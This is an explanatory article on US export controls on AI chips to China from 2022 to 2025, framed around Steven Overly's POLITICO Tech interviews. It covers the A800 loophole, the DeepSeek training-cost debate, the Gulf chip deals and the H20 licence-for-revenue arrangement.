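# Steven Overly on US-China technology competition, chip export controls and AI

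## Overly's trade reporting and the first chip controls, 2021 to 2024

Steven Overly is a Washington journalist who has covered technology and trade for POLITICO. From 2023 he hosted its podcast POLITICO Tech, where he interviewed officials, company executives, investors and analysts. He repeatedly covered the contest between the United States and China over advanced technology, particularly the chips that train and run AI models. The Biden administration restricted the sale of those chips to China in October 2022, tightened the restrictions a year later and extended them to a specialised kind of memory in December 2024. Overly was a trade reporter when the restrictions were introduced and was hosting the podcast by the time they were tightened.

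### From tech lobbying to trade

Overly started at The Washington Post, where, according to his online biography, he reported on business and technology for seven years and for a time led its coverage of emerging technologies such as AI and driverless cars. He joined POLITICO in May 2017, according to Talking Biz News' *Politico taps Overly as editorial director of Politico Live*, to cover the technology industry after the 2016 election, when Washington was investigating the large platforms over privacy, disinformation and market power. Roush (2023), in *Overly to host “Politico Tech” podcast*, dates his move to global trade to early 2021, the start of the Biden administration. On that beat he wrote about steel, semiconductors and food prices, travelled with cabinet secretaries and followed the growing tension between Washington and Beijing. When he changed beats, he had spent nearly four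 years watching technology companies lobby the government, which would soon restrict what some of them could sell.

The podcast began in 2023. In April 2025, Annie Allen, the executive producer of POLITICO's events business, made Overly the business's editorial director. By her count he had hosted and produced 381 episodes, and she told staff that he would keep hosting for the time being. He was still hosting that December, when he interviewed Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, for POLITICO's *What's behind Trump's new Tech Force*. That episode was still at the top of POLITICO's listing on the audio service TuneIn in May 2026.

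In September 2026 POLITICO launched Decoded, a technology-policy venture that draws on nearly 50 journalists, and the old podcast feed became The Decoded Podcast. It is unclear who hosts it. Roush (2026), in *Politico launches Decoded, a tech policy coverage initiative*, names the executive editor and the four newsletter writers but no podcast host. A directory page, Pod Engine's *POLITICO Tech*, still has "Hosted by Steven Overly" above episodes from October 2026. This is weak evidence that he hosts the new show, because the page gives a total of 1,053 episodes going back to March 2020, three years before POLITICO Tech existed, so the entry evidently covers everything POLITICO has put on the feed.

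### Why AI chips became a security matter

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before certain goods, software or know-how may go to a foreign country or buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on chips. Few people outside the trade had heard of it before 2022. The Wire China, introducing an interview with the bureau's former head Alan Estevez, wrote that the chip rules then turned it into "the gatekeeper of America's crown jewels of technology", with power over the sales of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips.

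An AI chip is a processor that carries out many simple calculations in parallel, as training and running an AI model requires. The total processing power available for that work is called compute. The same hardware can train a chatbot or help model a nuclear explosion. In the October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), officials at the Bureau of Industry and Security expressed concern about China's use of advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, improve autonomous systems for radar and electronic warfare, and refine the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons. They also objected to its use of AI tools to track its own citizens.

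Officials also argued that an American exporter who sells a chip to a Chinese university or internet company cannot easily know whether it will stay there. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese government works to remove the barriers between civilian research, commercial industry and the defence sector.

That reasoning was an argument against the method Washington had mostly used. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* describes the first Trump administration's method as an "actor-based approach". The administration put Chinese companies such as Huawei, the telecoms and chip-design group, on the Entity List, a BIS register of foreign parties that American firms need a licence to supply with specified goods. Such a list works badly if companies outside it freely pass goods to companies on it. In 2022 BIS kept the list but also began to control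 whole classes of product for all of China. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls this the most expansive export control action in decades.

### The rule of 7 October 2022

A partial disclosure of the policy on 1 September revealed that Nvidia and its rival AMD could no longer sell their best AI chips to China. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* recounts the weeks of confusion and criticism that followed before BIS published the full policy on 7 October.

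BIS now required a licence to send China any chip above a set level of performance, or any computer containing one. It said it would review most applications with a presumption of denial, meaning that the applicant would have to persuade the agency to approve the export. Many of these chips are made in Taiwan and fall outside ordinary American export rules, so BIS applied its foreign direct product rules, which extend a licence requirement to goods that foreign firms make with American technology or software.

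A ban on chips alone would have encouraged Chinese companies to make their own, so BIS also required licences for advanced chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls* calls this perhaps the most critical part of the package. BIS was more lenient with plants in China whose owners were from the United States or close partner countries, and would review their equipment applications case by case. It also issued a temporary licence for some manufacturing in China of goods for use elsewhere, to reduce the initial disruption to supply chains.

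The last part of the controls required "US persons", a category that includes citizens and green card holders, to get a licence before supporting the development or production of certain advanced chips in China. Earlier restrictions on such support generally applied only if the person knew that the work would serve a weapons programme. BIS dropped that condition for the most advanced chips, arguing that military-civil fusion made such knowledge hard to obtain. Ambrose (2022), in *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus*, reported that firms had to suspend some activities in China at once unless they secured exemptions. WITA, a Washington trade association, carried an account of panic on social media among engineers on both sides of the Pacific.

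Companies complained that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given them no chance to comment beforehand. BIS replied a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. That is a fair defence of acting quickly, but BIS had to spend the following year correcting definitions that industry might have helped it get right. The most consequential correction was to the definition of the chips themselves.

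### How the A800 slipped through

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined the restricted chips by performance figures and named no product. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes a second or more, counting both directions, and it had to score at least 4,800 for raw arithmetic. The score is the length in bits of each operation multiplied by the number of operations per second, in trillions. BIS gave the example that 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers score 4,800, as do 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. For both the data transfer rate and the number of operations per second, BIS used the highest figure in the manufacturer's manual or brochure.

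Nvidia's published figures for its A100 chip are 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a link of 600 gigabytes a second. The score is 16 × 312 = 4,992, slightly above the line, and the link speed sits exactly on it. The A100 therefore needed a licence. (Nvidia also advertises double the arithmetic speed for "sparse" data, where the chip can skip zeros, but BIS counted only the figure for ordinary dense data.)

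Nvidia then released the A800 for Chinese customers. It calculated as fast as the A100, so its score was also 4,992, but Nvidia had reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second. The chip therefore did not meet the first condition, and Nvidia sold it to China without a licence.

BIS had reason to test the link between chips, because developers train a large model on hundreds or thousands of chips at once. The chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, so a slow connection leaves expensive processors idle. But it doesn't slow the individual chips, and engineers can recover some of the lost time by arranging the work so that the chips communicate less. Nvidia also made a reduced version of its next generation, the H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek later used.

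On 17 October 2023 BIS rewrote the definition, effective 17 November. The law firm Baker McKenzie told its clients that the agency had replaced the link speed criterion with "performance density". Removing the link speed criterion was enough to bring the A800 under the controls, because the chip's score of 4,992 exceeded the 4,800 threshold that BIS had kept from the old rule.

The density test had a different purpose, although Export Compliance Daily reported that officials presented it as the measure that would capture the A800 and H800. BIS wanted the test to stop buyers from "simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips". Performance density is a chip's score relative to its silicon area. A chip that scores only 1,600 now needs a licence if its silicon area is small enough, because three such chips add up to 4,800. The agency also spared some products, including certain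 high-end chips for video games.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to many other countries. It offered most of them a presumption of approval, but withheld it where the buyer's parent company had its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A Chinese company could therefore no longer count on buying through a subsidiary abroad.

### The Kendler interview and the quarrel over costs

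About a week after the revision, Overly interviewed Thea Rozman Kendler, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration. The written record of the interview is a short episode description, in which POLITICO introduced Kendler as the official behind the latest rules and called the original controls "a direct hit at China's tech ambitions".

Kendler's department described a narrower target. On the day of the revision, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told reporters on a call that the controls protect technologies with clear implications for national security or human rights and that "the vast majority of semiconductors will remain unrestricted," according to Boak (2023) in *Biden’s chip war against China is ramping up*. Other Associated Press reports also covered the call. Beijing did not accept the distinction and protested the next day, vowing to take "all necessary measures"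 to protect its interests, according to Fortune's *China protests Biden’s ‘improper’ new chip controls* (2023).

Both descriptions are partly right. Most chips are ordinary parts for cars, phones and appliances, which the controls do not cover. But BIS itself argued that AI models can improve the design and use of weapons, and a company that trains commercial models needs the same chips as a military laboratory. If the aim is to keep those chips from the Chinese armed forces, and nobody can reliably distinguish military users from civilian ones, the controls have to hold back China's civilian AI companies too. Supporters of the policy could accept that consequence. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, argued that despite some flaws, the administration had got the scope, the scale and above all the timing right.

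The Bureau of Industry and Security received 43 relevant comments on the 2022 rule and answered them in the text of the revision. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and that cautious firms would "over-comply" by giving up legal sales. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that the controls would damage American industry by shutting out basic products, and that foreign suppliers, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap.

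Of this objection's two predictions, lost sales are close to certain, since a presumption of denial exists to prevent sales. The other, that Chinese products will take over, depends on what Chinese factories can make. They can make many basic components, so the constituent had a point there. For the most advanced AI chips, the equipment controls were supposed to stop Chinese manufacturers from filling the gap, and in the first year an American company, Nvidia, moved into it with the A800. The longer-term worry is harder to dismiss, because a Chinese company that cannot rely on Nvidia has a reason to pay for a domestic alternative, even a poor one, and the money helps the alternative improve.

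BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that put American companies at a disadvantage, and that it had narrowed its definitions. The narrower definitions addressed the complaint about breadth but not the one about substitutes. The agency also could not treat lost business as a purely private matter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the controls, American leadership in science, engineering and manufacturing is itself a requirement of national security. Chip companies pay for research out of sales, so a control that costs them a large market can weaken the lead it is meant to protect. Neither side had shown how large that effect would be.

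### Subsidies and talk of conflict, spring 2024

The administration combined chip controls with subsidies for domestic factories under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. In the spring of 2024, Overly interviewed Michael Schmidt, director of the Commerce Department office that awarded the subsidies, for an episode titled "How many chips does $29 billion buy?" The occasion was a $6.14 billion award to Micron Technology, which POLITICO described as the fourth and last maker of leading-edge chips to get a subsidy. According to the episode description, Schmidt "breaks down the deals and explains what comes next".

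The two halves of the policy address different fears. Export controls limit what China can buy, while subsidies reduce US dependence on factories in Asia, which an earthquake, a blockade or a war could cut off. The subsidies also give chipmakers something in return for the policy as a whole, though the companies that receive them aren't always the ones that the controls hurt. Micron makes memory chips in its own plants and qualified for a factory grant. Nvidia, which lost sales to the controls, designs chips and pays other companies to make them.

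Within days of the Schmidt episode, Overly spoke to Jacob Helberg, who had helped to push through the law that forces the sale of TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Helberg now wanted Congress to prepare for a future conflict with China centred on AI. This went well beyond the case made by Commerce officials, who had argued for keeping certain tools from a rival's military, which one can support without expecting a war. POLITICO told listeners that Helberg was a senior policy adviser at Palantir Technologies and also sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Palantir sells data and AI software to the American military and would stand to gain if Congress took his advice.

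### High-bandwidth memory, December 2024

Republicans in Congress welcomed the Biden administration's rules and pressed for stricter ones, according to The Wire China (2025). BIS kept adding to the rules until January 2025. The third major round of chip controls came on 2 December 2024, after months of delay while the administration tried to win foreign partners' support and address some of industry's concerns. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that BIS blocked more kinds of chipmaking equipment, added 140 entities to its restrictions and, for the first time, stopped shipments of high-bandwidth memory to China.

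High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. Without it, an AI chip is idle much of the time, so any company that wants to build an advanced AI chip needs a supply of this memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that the memory makes up roughly half of the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

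Here BIS was finally addressing Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's chips. The 2022 and 2023 rules had kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, but Huawei was designing its own for the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to produce. Those chips still needed memory, so BIS barred sales of advanced memory to any customer in China and to any customer elsewhere whose owner is headquartered there. It applied the same terms to Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo.

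Raimondo called the controls the strongest the United States had ever enacted to degrade China's ability to make chips for its military. Axios (2024) reported that, on a call with reporters, she presented them as a foundation for the incoming Trump administration. Investors were less impressed, as early press reports had described the rules as lightweight, and markets rose. After a close reading, Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows the Chinese economy, reached the opposite view in *Slaying Self-Reliance*. It argued that the measures hit both Huawei and SMIC, the two companies on which China's hopes of self-sufficiency rested, and that Japanese and Dutch controls would probably follow. It still called the policy a gamble. CSIS judged that a successful cut-off would be a "devastating blow" to China's AI ambitions, but left open whether BIS could achieve one.

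## How Washington read DeepSeek, January 2025

On 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after BIS announced the memory controls, a small Chinese AI company called DeepSeek released a language model named V3. Few people in Washington noticed. DeepSeek, which belongs to a hedge fund and had about 150 engineers, released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. R1 was trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. R1 got little attention at first. A week after its release, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken OpenAI's ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

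On Monday 27 January investors sold technology shares. They had bought into American AI companies on the assumption that better models need ever more chips, and DeepSeek seemed to need far fewer. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, according to The Spectator's *Is AI the new arms race?* Kevin Xu, a technology investor interviewed for ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek*, thought the market's delayed reaction had to do with a White House announcement the week before. Three executives had pledged $500 billion for AI data centres, many people doubted that the industry needed so much, and then they found a paper describing a model that had cost a tiny fraction of that to train.

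### Three episodes in three days

Overly discussed the DeepSeek news on Tuesday 28 January with Bill Drexel, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. POLITICO called the release a wake-up call "that China's AI ambitions haven't been stifled" in the episode description, which CNAS reprinted in *Why Everyone Is Talking About China's DeepSeek* (2025). Drexel was to explain the release's significance, beginning with whether it meant that China was winning the AI race, but the description does not include his answer.

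Its wording sets a demanding test for the controls. Commerce officials had claimed a much narrower aim, but many people in Washington judged the policy by the broader standard. Some also thought Beijing had helped DeepSeek succeed. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* noted that three other Chinese labs had announced strong models at about the same time and judged that the government had probably orchestrated the releases. Xu explained the timing more simply, saying that Chinese companies like to finish their work before the Lunar New Year. DeepSeek was also an unlikely state champion, since its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had failed to raise venture capital and paid for the research out of the hedge fund.

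On 29 January Overly spoke to Lionel Barber, the biographer of Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Son was one of the three executives behind Stargate, the $500 billion pledge, and Politico described him as a shrewd political player as well as a power in technology. The timing was awkward for SoftBank. The day before, in an interview in *DeepSeek Prompts a Rethink* (Hendrix, 2025), the journalist Karen Hao had said that DeepSeek exposed the strategy of building ever larger data centres as fatally flawed. One model is limited evidence for that conclusion, and a method that makes each chip more productive can also be a reason to buy more chips, if customers want more AI at the lower price.

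The guest on 30 January was Bob Davis, a longtime journalist and Politico contributor. Trump was expected to begin imposing tariffs that Saturday, and Politico titled the episode "Trump's real trade fight with China: tech dominance". According to the episode description, Davis and Overly discussed how competition over technology would shape the coming trade war, in which new tariffs on China could expose American technology companies to retaliation.

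Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, a post that oversees BIS, linked trade and technology in the same way at his confirmation hearing that week. He wanted to back export controls "with a tariff model" so that China would take an American refusal seriously. He also accused DeepSeek of stealing American intellectual property and evading the rules to buy Nvidia's chips. Trump had responded much more warmly to DeepSeek that Monday. In remarks that ChinaTalk quotes at length, he called it a wake-up call for American industry but said a cheaper method would be good news if it was real.

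### How DeepSeek saved compute

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains DeepSeek's methods. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An ordinary model uses every parameter for every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5 per cent, for each token. DeepSeek's engineers divided much of the model into many small networks called experts. For each token, a routing step scores the experts and picks the best eight, which work alongside shared experts that handle every token. The model can therefore store a great deal, while the computation needed to run it depends on the smaller number of parameters.

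With this design, the router can send most tokens to a few experts and leave the chips that hold the others idle. To counter this, DeepSeek's engineers adjusted the router after every training step, making overloaded experts slightly less likely to be picked and underused ones slightly more likely.

DeepSeek also did most of the heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves memory and in theory doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover only a narrow range of values, so the usual remedy is to scale a whole table of numbers to fit. A single very large value can then shrink the rest so much that they lose detail. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier affected only its own group, and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 per cent of the error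 with 16-bit arithmetic.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Because the model's experts were spread across many machines, the chips would otherwise have spent about as much time exchanging data as calculating. The engineers made the exchanges run in the background and sent each token to at most four machines.

This was only partly a response to the export controls. To comply with them, Nvidia had slowed the links between chips in the same machine for some models, including the H800. But the narrowest point in DeepSeek's system was the network between machines, which carried 50 gigabytes a second against 160 inside the machine. The slowdown did not affect that network, so owners of unrestricted chips had much the same problem to solve. The controls probably had more to do with DeepSeek's decision to avoid splitting single calculations across several chips, a common technique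 that needs constant exchange of data between them and slows down badly when the links are slow.

R1 added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with the base version of V3 and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a computer can check. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers. The researchers then graded every answer against its own group:

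advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training shifts the model towards the right answers, most strongly on problems it rarely solves. An older method trains a second model, usually of similar size, to estimate how well an answer is going. DeepSeek did without this second model, which saved memory and compute.

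On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest for high school students, this training raised the model's score from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The model's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the researchers put the final R1 through further rounds of training, some of them on selected examples. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, in mathematics and competitive programming. It scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, against 79.2 for o1. It did worse than o1 on graduate-level science questions, at 71.5 per cent to 75.7, and much worse on short factual questions, at 30.1 to 47.0.

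### What the $5.6 million covers

The number that alarmed investors comes from a table in the V3 report. DeepSeek counted the hours its chips ran and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. In a revised version of the R1 paper, Guo and colleagues did the same for R1.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
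| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| V3, total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |
| R1, all stages, on top of V3 | 147,000 | $0.294 million |

A rough check supports the figure, which some commentators suspected was false. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token of text. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, DeepSeek would have needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's advertised speed on 16-bit numbers, which is ordinary for a well-run system.

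The comparisons people drew from the figure were much weaker. DeepSeek's engineers wrote in the report that the figure excludes their earlier research and their experiments with designs and data, which means it leaves out any failed attempts before the final run. It also leaves out the purchase of the chips, because DeepSeek runs its own data centre and the $2 is a notional rent. At an assumed $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million, excluding buildings, electricity and salaries.

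Gregory Allen, a CSIS analyst, made the same objection in written testimony to the House science committee, where he listed hundreds of earlier experiments among the missing costs. He also mistakenly listed the final tuning, which the table includes at $10,000. Hao's comparison shows how misleading the figure could be. She compared DeepSeek's $6 million with $10 billion or more for the leading American companies, but no single training run at the time cost anywhere near that much. DeepSeek had made training cheaper, but nobody could tell from these numbers by how much.

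### Had the export controls failed?

Two days after the sell-off, Brookings (2025) argued that the export controls might be accelerating China's progress, because engineers with little compute were learning to use it well. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told AFP that the shortage had forced DeepSeek to train more efficient models and that the controls were "ineffective at preventing other countries from developing frontier models". The claim that scarcity made Chinese engineers more efficient is separate from the claim that the controls failed, and the evidence for each is different.

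There is decent evidence that scarcity changed how Chinese engineers worked. Hao reported in The Wall Street Journal in May 2023 that Chinese researchers were combining several kinds of Nvidia chip with Chinese ones, which American companies avoided by buying the newest model in bulk. DeepSeek's programmers went further than most and wrote some instructions at a level below Nvidia's standard software. But DeepSeek published its methods, and Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz pointed out in Just Security that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could apply the same savings to tens of thousands of advanced chips. Efficiency can make up for a shortage of compute only while competitors with more compute neglect it. Heim and Pilz also argued that with more chips, DeepSeek itself could have trained a stronger model and served more users.

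The timing of the rules weakens the claim that the controls had failed. DeepSeek could legally buy the H800 until BIS tightened the rules in October 2023. Had the Biden administration acted sooner, according to IGCC, a University of California research institute, DeepSeek might have had to train R1 on its older A100s, which would have been slower and harder. R1 is therefore strong evidence that the 2022 rule had a gap, but it is little evidence about the 2023 rule and none about the memory controls of December 2024, which had been in place for less than two months.

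That argument assumes DeepSeek was truthful about its chips. Alexandr Wang, who ran the American data company Scale AI, claimed DeepSeek had far more of Nvidia's advanced chips than it could admit to. If he was right, the problem was enforcement, and a stricter rule would not have helped much unless BIS could also stop smuggling.

Defenders of the export controls expected the chip shortage to affect Chinese companies later. AEI's *Deepseek's AI Breakthroughs Don't Change the Fundamentals—but They Are a Warning* (2025) held that the controls still limited what those companies could do, and RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) rejected the conclusion that Washington should lift them. IGCC expected the controls to matter more as companies such as DeepSeek tried to grow. Heim and Pilz expected this too, because reasoning models like R1 give better answers when they spend longer on a problem, and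 a company therefore needs chips for every customer it serves as well as for training.

DeepSeek's own people gave this view some support. Shortly before the sell-off, Liang attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang. According to the account Xu considered most reliable, Liang told the premier that his company needed more chips and that the export controls really hurt. This is a second-hand leak, and an executive asking a government for help has every reason to stress his difficulties. The R1 paper, which is less open to that objection, concludes that better reasoning depends on hard questions, a reliable way of checking answers and sufficient compute. But Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, told Xu that local governments in China had plenty of chips lying around, so part of DeepSeek's trouble was getting access to chips already in the country.

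The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that members of both parties in Congress wanted tighter export controls, and several groups of lawmakers called for limits on the H20, the best chip that Nvidia could still sell to China without a licence. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through cloud services abroad, which the rules still allowed.

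### Chinese models and Chinese chips since R1

Chinese models have stayed close to the American ones. Semafor's *US should prepare for possibility of losing AI race to China* (2025) reported that two analysts writing in Foreign Affairs in June 2025 still put American companies ahead but saw the gap narrowing fast. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. The controls have not kept Chinese developers years behind, so Ding's scepticism has held up well on this point.

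The comparison of chips looks very different. In the autumn of 2025 Chris McGuire, who had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, went through the numbers in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Huawei's best AI chip was on paper slightly worse than the H100, which Nvidia had brought out three years earlier. By Huawei's own published plans, it would not make a better one until the end of 2027. The Commerce Department thought that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and a Bloomberg report implied about 300,000. Nvidia expected to make 5 million, each of them five or six times as powerful by McGuire's estimate. Even on the higher figure for Huawei and the lower one for Nvidia, the ratio of new computing power is

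(5,000,000 × 5) ÷ 300,000 ≈ 83

McGuire allowed for a wide range, from 10 to 100 times. He had helped to run the policy and had an interest in its success. His comparison also overstates the difference between the two countries' AI companies, because Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Chinese companies still have the Nvidia chips they bought earlier and can rent more abroad. But even if his estimate is several times too high, the gap is still very large. Huawei's history also suggests that the controls are one cause of it. In 2019 Huawei designed an AI chip that was, on paper, the most powerful in the world, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made it. After Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei produced no new AI chips until 2024, and the one it made then was far behind the leading chips.

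In 2026 Brookings attributed Chinese labs' shortage of compute to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Looser controls would not close a gap that large, though Xu doubted that money alone would either. He said that even with $100 billion, DeepSeek would have struggled to find enough chips to buy.

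The prediction that compute would become the constraint has therefore held up better than the claim that the controls had backfired. But the controls have not kept capable models out of Chinese hands. For some of the uses that worried BIS in 2022, such as military planning and logistics, a model some months old may be good enough. The shortage matters more for work that needs large numbers of chips at once, such as training the next generation of models or running AI for millions of customers.

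## Chips as a bargaining matter in trade talks, 2025 and 2026

The shortage of compute made American chips valuable to Beijing, and in 2025 the Trump administration began using access to them in trade negotiations. Biden officials had refused to do this. When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese officials asked her to relax the export controls, and she replied that the United States does not negotiate over national security. In July 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, said that renewed sales of an Nvidia chip were part of a trade deal over magnets.

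### Tariffs before chips

Trump began with a 10 per cent tariff on all imports from China in early February 2025. On 6 February, Overly discussed the tariff with Chad Bown, a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank. They covered its implications for technology companies and online retailers in both countries, according to POLITICO's *Trump's (latest) tech war with China begins* (2025).

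A tariff taxes what Americans buy from China, while an export control limits what China can buy from the United States. A president who imposes a tariff to win concessions can lower it once he gets them. The chip controls are harder to trade away because BIS justified them by the danger that Chinese weapons designers would use the chips, and a Chinese promise to buy soybeans would not reduce that danger.

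On 3 April, the day after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, Overly spoke to Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations and a former US trade representative. Politico wrote in the episode description that technology issues had become "a bargaining chip" for countries seeking lower tariffs. It gave the sale of TikTok and foreign taxes on digital services as examples, but did not yet include export controls.

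A week later Trump pulled back most of those tariffs but raised the one on China to 125 per cent. Overly's guest on 10 April was Nazak Nikakhtar, a Commerce Department official in Trump's first term and now a partner at the law firm Wiley. According to the description, which does not include her reasons, she discussed how Beijing could retaliate against the technology industry and why she thought the economic pain was necessary. People who favour tariffs this high usually argue that companies will not move their supply chains out of China until staying costs more than leaving. But new factories take years to build, and Beijing can retaliate at once. It had already started to do so on 4 April, when it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them.

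### The tiered rule and the Gulf deals

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that sorted the world's countries into three tiers for access to AI chips. Eighteen close partners could buy almost freely, and China and the other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost nothing. Everyone else, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, India and Switzerland, faced a ceiling. BIS set it at a total score of 790 million per country up to the end of 2027, in the same units that it uses for single chips. Nvidia's H100 scores 15,824, so the ceiling came to

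790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips

Data centre operators with special approval could exceed the limit. Officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries and to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and allied countries.

BIS never enforced the rule. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, it announced that it would write a replacement. Industry and partner governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The agency formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, and until then exporters could not be sure which parts of its guidance still applied.

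Trump landed in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and a large group of technology executives followed him there. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, said it would buy 18,000 of Nvidia's newest chips. American and Emirati officials then unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the campus could power 2.5 million chips, fifty times the ceiling in the abandoned rule.

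On 15 May Overly interviewed Mohammed Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute, for an episode titled "Compute, not crude". According to Politico, Soliman described a relationship driven by technology as well as oil and security, and explained why the United States needs the arrangement to stay ahead of China. This is a reasonable argument, since Gulf states have the capital and energy that AI companies want, and a government that builds on Nvidia's chips has less reason to buy Huawei's. But if a local operator rents the chips to Chinese customers, they add to China's compute. The tiered rule would have addressed this risk through common limits. The Trump administration instead went deal by deal, which let it demand investment in return but left the safeguards to each negotiation.

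### The H20, barred and then sold

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay below the tighter limits BIS set in October 2023. A comparison with two of Nvidia's unrestricted designs shows that the H20 is slow at arithmetic but has fast memory.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second (trillions) | BIS score | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3.35 |
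| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4.8 |

Training depends mainly on arithmetic, so the H20 is a poor chip for it. But when a model answers a user, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly as the text grows, and the H20 can compete with the H100 at this task. The long outputs of reasoning models such as R1 made the H20 even more useful.

On 9 April 2025, the day Trump raised the tariff on Chinese goods to 125 per cent, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on stock and orders it could no longer use. In mid-July the company announced that officials had promised to grant the licences. Lutnick tied the decision to the agreement under which China would resume its magnet exports. He also argued that Chinese developers who worked with American chips would become addicted to American technology. Linking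 the licences to magnets makes the export control a concession to be traded, while the argument about addiction is at least a judgement about security and would apply even if China had no magnets to offer.

In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales, after first asking for 20. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications, so the arrangement was legally doubtful. It also fits badly with the purpose of a licence. If the H20 is dangerous in Chinese hands, a payment to the US government does not make it safer, and if it is harmless, Nvidia should not need a licence. The payment could be defended if the H20 was a close case, in which a modest benefit can tip the decision, but that defence requires some estimate of the risk, and the administration offered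 none.

Overly discussed the sales on 14 August with Dean Ball, who had left the White House that week. Ball had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan as a senior policy adviser in the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The plan, published three weeks before the interview, called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls. Politico lists "Trump allowing China to buy American microchips" among the interview's topics, without giving Ball's view.

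At the end of July, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in its H20 chip, and officials then discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

### Rare earths as counter-leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals, and the strong magnets that contain them go into electric motors, missiles and disk drives. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's supply. In April 2025 Beijing introduced export licences, which slowed exports so much that some foreign carmakers halted production within weeks. Washington retaliated in late May by restricting sales of chip design software to China, and lifted those restrictions in early July after Beijing agreed to speed up its licences.

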